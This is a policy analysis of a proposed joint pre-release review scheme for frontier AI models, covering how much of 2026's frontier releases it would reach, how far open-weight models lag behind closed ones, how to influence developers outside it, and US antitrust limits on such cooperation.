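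The association has since tightened the rules. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, later praised the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing. Neither study's data covers the years after these changes, so their poor results apply to Responsible Care without outside checks.

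### Conditions that differ for AI

The table compares the two programmes with voluntary review of AI models as it stood in early December 2026.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO staff and people from other operators | The company itself | Evaluators the developer selects, and government testers by agreement |
| Cost of a bad result or of leaving | Pressure from other operators, loss of insurance, action by the NRC | Mostly embarrassment among peers | Possible bad publicity; no reported power to block a release |
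| Participation | Every US nuclear utility | 160 of about 1,500 companies in 1996, with about a third of the plants | A few leading developers |
| Competition between members | Limited by regulation | Normal | A median lead of 49 days |
| Source | CSIS; Devanney; E&E News; King and Lenox | King and Lenox | Transluce; Tom's Hardware; Epoch AI |

Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few, and an accident at one harms the others' reputations. But when INPO began, regulation limited competition between operators, so a plant that spent an extra month fixing a fault was unlikely to lose its customers to another. An AI developer that took an extra month could lose most of its lead. Operators could also show a visiting engineer how they ran a reactor without giving away the main source of their profits. A thorough reviewer would want to see an AI developer's training methods, which may be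 the main source of its profits.

The penalty in the nuclear industry came largely from outside INPO, through the insurers and the NRC. SAFA would have no government oversight under its founders' plan, and competition law limits how far an industry body can punish companies itself. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders" who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge each company. They thought independent certifiers or the press might fill that role as well as governments.

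Outsiders also need data to judge whether a voluntary program works. King and Lenox could compare 3,606 chemical plants only because federal law required each one to report its emissions in the same form every year. AI developers have no equivalent public record of how often their models cause harm or come close to it. Researchers might therefore be unable to tell if joint review had as little effect as Responsible Care did in its first decade.

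## How to measure the share of frontier releases that is reviewed

A joint scheme can only examine the models its members submit. Its reach in a given period is its coverage:

coverage = reviewed frontier releases ÷ all frontier releases

Joint review does not yet cover any frontier releases, so we can only calculate potential coverage, the share of releases that would be reviewed if a scheme's members submitted every frontier model they released. The calculations here treat Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies planning SAFA, as the only members.

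Whether the share of frontier releases that is reviewed is shrinking depends mainly on which models count as frontier models. Many people expect it to shrink as more developers reach the frontier, and the Chinese developer Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 strengthened that expectation, although one model does not establish a trend. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, and that Kimi K3 then beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in a public comparison of front-end coding.

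The numerator also needs a rule for which releases count as reviewed. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American testing institutes jointly examined its hacking ability and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The review came after customers had access but before the release of the weights, which Moonshot could not undo. A scheme would need a rule, set in advance, for whether such a case counts. It would also need a minimum standard, or a two-day review would raise coverage as much as a thorough one.

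### The releases of 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), used earlier for the median lead of 49 days, puts models on a common scale even when they were not all tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI infers the difficulty of each benchmark from overlapping results and gives more weight to the more informative benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with the scale fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a model 5 points behind the leader could handle tasks about half as long.

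Epoch AI's dataset of 1 September lists 58 models released in 2026, the last of them on 13 August. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released 25 of these, or 43%. That figure is a poor measure of coverage because the list includes many small, cheap models that aren't frontier models, such as GPT-5.4 Nano. Alibaba alone has nine entries. The list also omits Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the year's most capable models at hacking.

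The table counts the models closer to the frontier. The first three columns of numbers cover models that score at least 150, grouped by release date. The last three cover the whole period from January to 13 August and use other definitions of the frontier, which the next part explains.

| Developer | 150 or more, Jan–Mar | 150 or more, Apr–Jun | 150 or more, 1 Jul–13 Aug | Within 8 points of the leader | Within 5 points of the leader | Records |
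|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Moonshot | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thinking Machines | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
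| All developers | 7 | 13 | 15 | 28 | 15 | 4 |

The Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek made nine of the 16 outside models that scored at least 150, and American developers made the other seven. The French developer Mistral does not affect the result under any of these definitions, because its one entry for 2026 scored 142.5, about 19 points behind the leader at the time.

### Coverage under three definitions

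The narrowest definition counts a release as frontier only if it scores higher than every model released before it or on the same day. A looser definition counts every release within a set distance of the highest score so far. A third counts every release at or above a fixed score, such as 150, no matter how high the top score has risen.

| Definition of a frontier release | Potential coverage, 2025 | Potential coverage, 2026 to 13 August |
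|---|---|---|
| Sets a record | 7 of 7 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Within 5 points of the leader | 22 of 26 (85%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Within 8 points of the leader | 32 of 46 (70%) | 18 of 28 (64%) |
| Scores 150 or more | 6 of 6 (100%) | 19 of 35 (54%) |

If the frontier is defined as the models that took the lead, coverage has not shrunk. GPT-4 and the models that later took the lead set 18 records between March 2023 and August 2026, 13 of them by OpenAI, three by Anthropic and two by Google. New flagship models since then include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes as the company's most capable model for technical work. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, so a developer other than these three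 has probably not taken the lead with an open-weight model. These figures don't rule out a record by a closed model from xAI or Meta.

However, a scheme that reviewed only record-setters would miss many models that are nearly as capable. Claude Opus 5 would have needed no review when it came out in July, because its score of 161.6 was just below the record of 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set in June. GPT-5 Pro would have needed a review in 2025 because it beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

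**Distance from the leader.** If only models within 5 points of the leader count, potential coverage rose from 85% in 2025 to 93% in 2026. The only outside model to qualify in 2026 was xAI's Grok 4.20, in February. Four qualified in 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Kimi K2 Thinking and a Qwen3 model from Alibaba.

The result is fragile because Kimi K3 missed the limit by only 0.15 points, and its 90% confidence interval (154.7 to 159.7) includes that day's limit of 157.5. Widening the limit to 6 points adds Kimi K3, Meta's Muse Spark and one Google model, and lowers 2026 coverage to 83%. Coverage is 74% at 7 points and 64% at 8. From 2025 to 2026, coverage rose with a limit of 5, 6 or 7 points but fell with a limit of 8.

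Even the fall in coverage under the 8-point definition may not be a trend. In 2026, coverage went from 75% in the first quarter to 70% in the second and 50% in the first six weeks of the third. It had also dropped to 50% in the third quarter of 2025, then recovered to 80% in the fourth. With about ten releases a quarter, two or three launches can move the figure by 20 percentage points or more.

Epoch AI also recalculates all its scores together when new results come in, so a model can cross the threshold for review months after its release. In Epoch AI's table from late May, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1, which was 2.6 points behind the leader at its launch. By September, its score was 152.6 and the gap was 6.0. If review were required for models within 5 points of the leader, Muse Spark would have needed one under the May figures but not the September ones. A working scheme would have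 to fix the score on a particular date.

When the frontier is defined by **a fixed level**, a score of at least 150, the share has clearly shrunk. All six models that reached that level in 2025 came from the three companies. In 2026 the companies' share was 86% in the first quarter, 54% in the second and 40% between 1 July and 13 August.

Some of this fall was bound to happen with a fixed threshold. GPT-5 set a record with a score of 150 in August 2025, but a year later the leading model scored more than 12 points higher. Outsiders who reach a fixed threshold keep releasing models above it, so their share tends to rise until every serious developer has passed it. Raising the threshold to 155 only delays the fall. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released all nine of the models scoring at least 155 that came out in the first half of 2026, but only five of the ten that came out in the following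 six weeks.

More developers are now reaching these levels, but the first outsider isn't necessarily getting there sooner. The best member model passed 145 in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 followed 84 days later. The gap was 194 days for 150, which Grok 4.20 was the first outside model to pass, and 217 days for 155, where Kimi K3 was first. Three round-number thresholds are not much evidence, but they suggest that the leaders' head start isn't disappearing. However, more outsiders now follow the first one. Four more developers passed 155 within a month of Kimi K3.

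The choice between these definitions depends on the danger. A fixed level is the right test if a model becomes dangerous once it can help someone carry out a particular attack, because that danger doesn't go away when a better model comes out. If the concern is abilities that nobody has seen before, they are most likely to appear in the models closest to the lead. A scheme could use both definitions, with a full review for models near the lead and a shorter one for any others above the fixed level. But a general index is only a rough guide to either danger. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field, and this might be true of a model that is unusually good at biology.

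Which developers count as close to the frontier also depends on the ranking used. On the coding agent index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place in September with 62. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 54. A month earlier, the previous version of Meta's model had been 6 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's general index. Points on the two indexes are not equivalent, but a one-point gap is small on either. A scheme concerned with coding or hacking would therefore have more reason to include Meta than the general index suggests.

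Potential coverage also depends on which developers join, though getting them to join is a separate problem. If xAI and Meta joined the three companies, potential coverage in 2026 would be 100% within 5 points, 79% within 8 points and 71% at the fixed level of 150. Almost all the releases still not covered would come from Chinese developers.

### Dilution

Suppose members release 12 frontier models in a year, all reviewed, and outsiders release three without review. Coverage is 12 ÷ 15, or 80%. If outsiders release 18 unreviewed models the next year and members again release 12 reviewed ones, coverage falls to 12 ÷ 30, or 40%.

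Now suppose each unreviewed release has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n such releases does so is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

At 1% per release, this is about 3% for three releases, about 17% for 18, and about 15% for the 16 outside models that scored at least 150 between January and mid-August 2026. The 1% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real number.

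The other weak assumption is that serious incidents occur independently across releases. Developers copy one another's methods and sometimes train on one another's outputs, so several models may have the same fault. In that case, the chance of at least one serious incident is lower than the formula gives, but a fault found in one model is more likely to appear in others. The first model to make a dangerous ability publicly available also adds more risk than the tenth, although the tenth may be the first without working safeguards.

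Coverage can also fall without any increase in risk. If members cut their releases from 12 to six while outsiders stay at three, coverage drops from 80% to 67% (6 ÷ 9). The three unreviewed releases still carry a combined risk of about 3%. The total risk may even fall, since reviewed models still carry some risk and fewer of them are released. If review halves a model's risk from 1% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one release causes serious harm falls from 8.6% with 15 releases to 5.8% with nine.

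This assumes that customers don't switch to the outsiders' models. If members release fewer models and their customers do switch, the three unreviewed models may do more harm than before, even though their number hasn't changed.

Members could just as easily raise the percentage by splitting one model into several releases, which would make no one safer. On 9 July, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), which all scored above 155 and count as three covered releases. If each developer's releases on the same day count once, potential coverage at the fixed level of 150 in 2026 falls from 54% to 48%. OpenAI presumably had commercial reasons for releasing three versions, but a scheme that advertised its coverage would give members another reason to do so. The scheme should therefore publish the number of unreviewed frontier releases next to the percentage.

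Counting releases also gives a model that millions of people use the same weight as one that hardly anybody runs. Weighting by use would correct this, but the result could depend on whether use is measured by volume of text or by revenue. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to many models. Eight of the ten most used models there in August 2026, measured by volume of text, were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. But closed models took 96% of the revenue on the same marketplace between May and September 2025, according to the Linux Foundation. The periods differ, and OpenRouter handles only part of the market. Even so, a scheme that covered only closed models could have very high coverage by revenue and low coverage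 by volume.

### How long it takes open-weight models to catch up

When a member holds back a dangerous model, it only delays public access to the model's abilities until somebody else releases an equivalent. Coverage doesn't measure the length of this delay, so a scheme needs to measure it separately. Open-weight equivalents matter most because nobody can recall them after release.

To estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers usually take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases. Estimates from 2026 range from about three to eight months.

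| What the tests measure | Open-weight models | Lag | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| General capability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | June 2026 | yaroslavvb |
| General capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | July 2026 | CAISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
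| Length of tasks | Fitted trend for open-weight models | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Barry |
| General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |

GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June, is three to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched it with GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's general index, which gives a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On Epoch AI's September scores, the first model to reach GLM-5.2's level was Gemini 3 Pro, released almost seven months earlier.

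Part of the disagreement probably comes from public benchmarks. Developers can train for tests they know, and Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. CAISI's results fit this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's own private test, they scored 42% and 78%. The two tests cover different kinds of programming, so training for the public test may not explain the whole difference. CAISI also noted that Z.ai had claimed GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on CAISI's private test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

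CAISI's estimates of the lag tend to be longer than most. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and thought the gap was widening, while Artificial Analysis's index showed the gap holding roughly steady. The Decoder suggests that CAISI, as a government agency, probably has a political agenda. That is possible, but private tests would also show a longer lag if developers had trained their models for the public ones.

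The gap in hacking ability may have narrowed. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for two models from 2026. The institute gave the models 70 short tasks and a longer exercise, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the long exercise. UK AISI considers the long exercise weaker evidence because it had fewer long exercises than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of a long plan.

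A later estimate does not continue that trend. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so the lag may not have grown since the summer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. General indexes give shorter lags than these specialised tests. A developer deciding whether to hold back a model because of its hacking ability should use the hacking estimate.

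The average general lag has changed less than headlines suggest. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap had widened slightly by the spring of 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, matched GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch AI's September scores. It came out 133 days after GPT-5.4 Pro, or 144 days counting to the planned publication of Kimi K3's weights. Kimi K3 was an impressive model, but its lag was close to the four-month average.

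A lag in months is also different from a gap in points. The open-weight models that were four months behind in May were on average 8 points below the leader, a gap that would normally take seven months to close at the frontier's pace of about 14 points a year. One reason for the mismatch is that closed models improve in jumps. If a new leader passes a certain score by a wide margin, the lag of an open-weight model that later reaches that score is counted from the new leader's release date. The lag can then be short even if the open-weight model is still far behind in ability. Policymakers who hear "four months behind" may therefore underestimate the difference in ability.

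Someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and according to Tom's Hardware it needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 below. An amateur at home is therefore much more than four months behind. A criminal group or a government could rent the hardware, and anyone can pay a hosting company to run the model, although the host could then monitor its use.

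### What a delay achieves

Suppose an open-weight equivalent will appear 93 days after a closed model is ready, the lag Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A 30-day review would delay public access to the model's abilities by 30 days, and permanently blocking the release would delay it by at most 93 days. That maximum would rise to seven months with a lag of 210 days, which is near the top of the range for hacking.

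This calculation assumes that the open-weight developer finishes on the same day regardless of what the member does. But a developer that relies on distillation cannot copy a model's outputs until the model is available, so delaying the original by 30 days could delay the copy by up to 30 days. Nobody has measured how much of the lag depends on distillation, so the example's 93 days is a cautious estimate of what a block would gain.

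The lag helps only if defenders use it. UK AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. A review that gave security teams access on day 0 would add its 30 days to that time. A review that withheld the model from everyone would delay defenders as much as attackers, and defenders would have only 63 days to prepare after the model's release.

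A closed rival may be the first to release an equivalent of a withheld model. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, and OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale on 23 April. In CAISI's tests, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Mythos was clearly ahead on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. It scored 57%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 39% on the puzzles and 21% on ExploitBench. Holding back Mythos therefore kept an unusual ability to build attacks off the market for a while, but customers could already buy general hacking ability from OpenAI, with OpenAI's safeguards in place.

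Both companies would belong to a joint scheme, and an agreement between them could have dealt with that case but not with Z.ai or Moonshot. UK AISI also cautions that the lag measured up to mid-2026 does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the sudden improvement that Mythos and GPT-5.5 brought in April. They may take longer than usual because the jump was unusually large. A scheme that relied on the average lag could therefore release a model months earlier than necessary, or keep withholding one after an equivalent was already free to download. To avoid both mistakes, its reviewers would have to test the leading open-weight models as they come out, including those from developers that never join. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reportedly does not cover open-weight models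 so far.

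## What a private group can do about developers outside it

The members of a joint scheme can test an outsider's model once it is on the market, but they can't make its developer hand it over earlier or act on what they find. They can only make joining more attractive or staying out less attractive. Benefits for joining work on developers that have some reason to join, and competition law limits how far members can put outsiders at a disadvantage, because they are rivals.

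### Why developers stay out

The cost of review may keep some developers from joining. A large company can lend reviewers a few engineers for a month, but a start-up with one model and six months of funding may have nobody to spare, and it earns nothing from the model while it waits for the review to finish.

Others disagree with the plan. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, so free testing would not change his mind. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objects mainly to who would write the rules, so a vote on them might satisfy him. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes his complaint about "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

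Open-weight developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai want people to download their models and build on them. When a closed model does badly in a review, its developer can often launch it with tighter filters or sell it only to selected customers. Those compromises don't work for open weights, because users can remove the filters and pass the files on. An open-weight developer is therefore more likely to have to give up the whole release after a bad result.

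A developer may also answer to another government. A Chinese developer in a scheme run by American companies would have to show them its unreleased models, and either the Chinese or the American government could object. But developers from different countries can still cooperate. The French developer Mistral signed a common safety text in Paris on 9 November with six other companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

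These reasons overlap. Moonshot is a Chinese open-weight developer, so resolving one objection would still leave the other. Some developers may also be outside only because nobody has invited them. Musk himself proposed joint review, but xAI is not among SAFA's founders.

### Why open weights need a stricter review

Nobody can recall published model weights. Even if the developer deletes the original page, copies remain on other people's computers, and users post altered versions under other names. If the developer publishes a corrected version, people who want the dangerous ability will keep the old one. A developer that keeps its weights private can switch every user to the corrected version at once.

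A review of an open-weight model has to catch a larger share of faults than a review of a closed one, because the faults it misses last longer. Suppose reviewers find 80% of serious faults before launch, the developer of a closed model fixes each of the others after a month, and a fault in an open-weight model lasts for the two years that people keep using it. The open-weight faults last 24 times as long, so reviewers would have to find about 99% of them to keep total exposure the same. Nobody could show that a review had done this, because the total number of faults is unknown.

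Reviewers of an open-weight model should therefore focus less on whether its safeguards work and more on what it can do without them, including after fine-tuning on harmful material. They also need to leave a margin for later improvements in the software that runs AI agents. A model that falls just short of carrying out an attack today might succeed next year with better tools, and its weights will still be available.

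Open weights make it easier to check that a published model is the one reviewers examined. Reviewers can record a digital fingerprint of the files they tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. Anyone can then compare it with the fingerprint of the published files, which customers of a closed model cannot do.

A scheme could also ask open-weight developers to sell access through an API first and publish the weights after the review. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights 11 days after opening API access, for its own reasons. This approach costs the developer less than a full delay, because it has some income during the review, and it leaves publishing the weights, which is irreversible, until last. But 11 days is too short for a thorough review, and customers can misuse the model through the API in the meantime.

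### Open membership and the workload it creates

The simplest way to extend review is to let any developer join on published terms. This reaches companies that want the reputation that comes with membership or a say in the standards. A developer can avoid review by not applying, or by joining and doing as little as possible. The Paris text is open to new signatories, but the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, so signing commits a developer to little. A developer may also prefer another group, such as the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had more than 120 members in August and was proposing its own guidelines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

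Every new member also brings more models to review. If n members each release six models a year and every member reviews every other member's models, they perform 6 × n × (n − 1) reviews a year. A shared body that reviews each model once performs 6 × n. Under the table's assumptions, each review takes 30 days and releases are spread evenly over the year.

| Members | Reviews a year if all review each other | Reviews by each member | Under way at any time | Reviews a year by a shared body | Under way at any time |
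|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 12 | About 3 | 18 | About 1.5 |
| 8 | 336 | 42 | About 28 | 48 | About 4 |

When the group grows from three members to eight, the work of reviewing rises more than ninefold under mutual review but less than threefold with a shared body. A ninth member would add 96 reviews a year under mutual review but only six with a shared body. Small developers would be worst off under mutual review. One that released a single model a year alongside seven larger members would have to review 42 of their models in return for seven reviews of its own model.

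Mutual review could still work if only two rivals, rather than all of them, reviewed each release. If every member released six models a year, each would perform 12 reviews a year, however many members joined. Using two reviewers instead of seven would also expose fewer trade secrets, and fewer companies would need a secure place to run the model. A shared body would need only 48 reviews a year for eight members, but no second team would be there to catch a fault that its single team missed. Adding a second team would double its reviews to 96, the same number that eight members would perform under the two-rival rule.

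### Reaching developers that do not join

A scheme can publish its tests for anyone to run. Every developer can then use them, and outsiders can download and test open-weight models even if the developers refuse to take part. A developer that doesn't release its weights can run the tests privately and publish only the good results. Any developer can also train its model on published questions, so the scheme would have to keep some questions unpublished and replace them regularly.

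Members could also pay for outsiders' reviews or lend them staff and computing time. This would help small developers that would accept a review if they could afford one, but it wouldn't cover the cost of delaying a release. In the earlier illustration, a review cost a developer 30, and the developer would choose one unprompted only if it cost less than 12. If the scheme covered staff and computing costs of 10, the review would still cost the developer 20 in delayed sales. A developer could also accept the help and then ignore the findings, unless the scheme paid only for completed reviews with published results.

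**Customers** have more influence, because they can refuse to buy. A bank or a hospital group could require proof of review in its contracts. This would affect any developer that sells to large organisations, wherever the developer is based. It would not affect those that sell mostly to consumers or give their models away, although a bank could still forbid its own staff and suppliers to use an unreviewed model. Customers could also share the work by accepting one common review instead of each demanding its own. More than 50 chemical companies already share assessments and audits of their suppliers through Together for Sustainability, according to Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*.

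Insurers could refuse to cover unreviewed models or charge more for them. For open-weight models, they could apply the condition to businesses that use the model, which may be easier to reach than a developer abroad. But a rich developer can cover its own losses, and a criminal doesn't buy insurance. Nuclear plants, by contrast, had few ways to do without it. Insurers may also find it simpler to exclude damage caused by AI than to judge the quality of a review.

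Many developers train and run their models on computers rented from cloud providers. These providers could require a review before a developer offers a new model from their data centres, and could refuse to host unreviewed open weights. These rules would affect start-ups and foreign developers that rent, and businesses that use open-weight models through a host. Developers with their own data centres could ignore the rules, and anyone with suitable hardware could still run a downloaded model.

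Other developers could rent computing power from a provider that doesn't ask about review. Even government restrictions have had such gaps. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that American export rules had a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips through overseas data centres, and that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address it. A few private companies are unlikely to enforce their conditions more widely than the government enforced its export rules.

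The cloud companies also have interests of their own. Google develops models and is a founder of SAFA. The newsletter aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon holds a stake in Anthropic. If these companies cut off a start-up's computing for refusing SAFA's review, they would be cutting off a competitor to developers they own or partly own. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was already worried in August that companies controlling chips, energy or construction could squeeze the developers that depend on them, though he called competition between models "pretty ferocious".

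### Four kinds of cooperation under US competition law

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that restrain trade, but courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They identify these in two ways, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. Some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing or a plain limit on output, are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without considering their benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

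A restriction can avoid the per se rule if it is ancillary, meaning necessary to a legitimate joint project. A promise not to leak another member's unreleased model would probably qualify, because nobody would share a model without that promise. An agreement not to launch before June is harder to defend as part of a testing programme.

The ban covers agreements, so a company has much more freedom when it acts alone. Anthropic could block OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025 and delay its own training in 2026 without anyone else's consent.

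**Sharing test methods** carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice (DOJ), which both enforce competition law, said in a joint statement on cybersecurity that competitors could normally exchange technical information about threats, such as attack signatures and defences. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as a useful model for sharing model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques. A new jailbreak test fits that description well.

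**Exchanging sensitive information** is riskier, and pre-release review involves a lot of it. A rival that examines an unreleased model learns what it can do and roughly when it will go on sale. The rival could then bring forward its own launch, or stop competing on a feature where it is sure to lose. Mondaq puts discussions of capabilities, release timing and training spending closer to the limit of what the law allows. A shared body could reduce the risk by keeping the details from the other members. If rivals review the models themselves, each would need testers who have no contact with its product teams.

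**Agreeing release dates** comes closest to an illegal limit on output. Lawfare points out that a pause is more credible if the companies specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but that these details also make it look like an agreement between competitors about when to bring products to market. A sincere concern for safety may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids led to dangerous work. The justices rejected the defence that competition itself was unreasonable.

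A joint scheme can lower this risk by letting each member choose its own launch date and requiring it to give reviewers the model 30 days earlier. This would be easier to defend than a shared calendar or a promise to wait for one another, because each member would still decide when to compete. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes a collective slowdown from joint investment in safety research with independent timetables. However, the 30-day rule would delay sales, and no court has ruled on such a rule for AI models.

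An agreement among members not to deal with outsiders is a group boycott. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could each decide not to supply a developer that skips review, but a joint decision would carry much more legal risk. The risk is greatest when the group controls something its rivals need to compete, which may include computing power. Joint purchasing decisions can also create legal risk for customers, so they can share audits but each should decide for itself what to buy. In 2020 the European Commission fined a group of ethylene buyers €260 million for coordinating how they negotiated prices.

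Even a standard with no boycott attached can exclude rivals. aicentral argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model can clear it. Producers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electric cables, used a standard against a rival product in a similar way. They packed a meeting of a fire-safety standards body with new members to vote down plastic conduit, and in 1988 the Supreme Court denied them immunity from a competition claim. A scheme is safer if outsiders can take part in setting the standards, appeal against a result and get tested without becoming members.

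Members-only benefits raise the same problem. Anthropic gave exclusive access to Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, its consortium for finding security holes in critical infrastructure. According to aicentral, an analysis in ProMarket argued that this could breach the Sherman Act. The analysis is not a legal ruling, and the restriction also kept a dangerous tool away from attackers. But the more valuable the benefits are, the more harm an excluded company can claim.

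### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei's proposals in his essay of 12 September included common safety standards and limits on the inputs to frontier models, such as the computing power used in training. He acknowledged that some of the coordination he wanted was legally difficult, and wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

OpenAI disagreed within days. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. He pointed to the airlines, which have long helped one another with safety, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. OpenAI and Anthropic may both be right, because Amodei wanted to coordinate the pace of development as well as safety. The talks Lehane defended appeared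 to concern safety cooperation rather than an agreement to slow development, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* notes. Joint review falls between the two, since its purpose is testing but it can delay a release.

Ferguson, stressing that this was his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption together. He thought they were asking for barriers against challengers. Stanley Woodward, the head of the DOJ's antitrust division, was more welcoming. On 17 September he said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI, and that any frontier laboratory that wanted a meeting would get one, though none had asked. By 7 October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* was reporting that AI companies had approached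 Congress and federal regulators and wanted a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's word "narrow", unless the request had grown or other companies were asking for more.

Two former officials who had often been tough on large technology companies also saw no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products.

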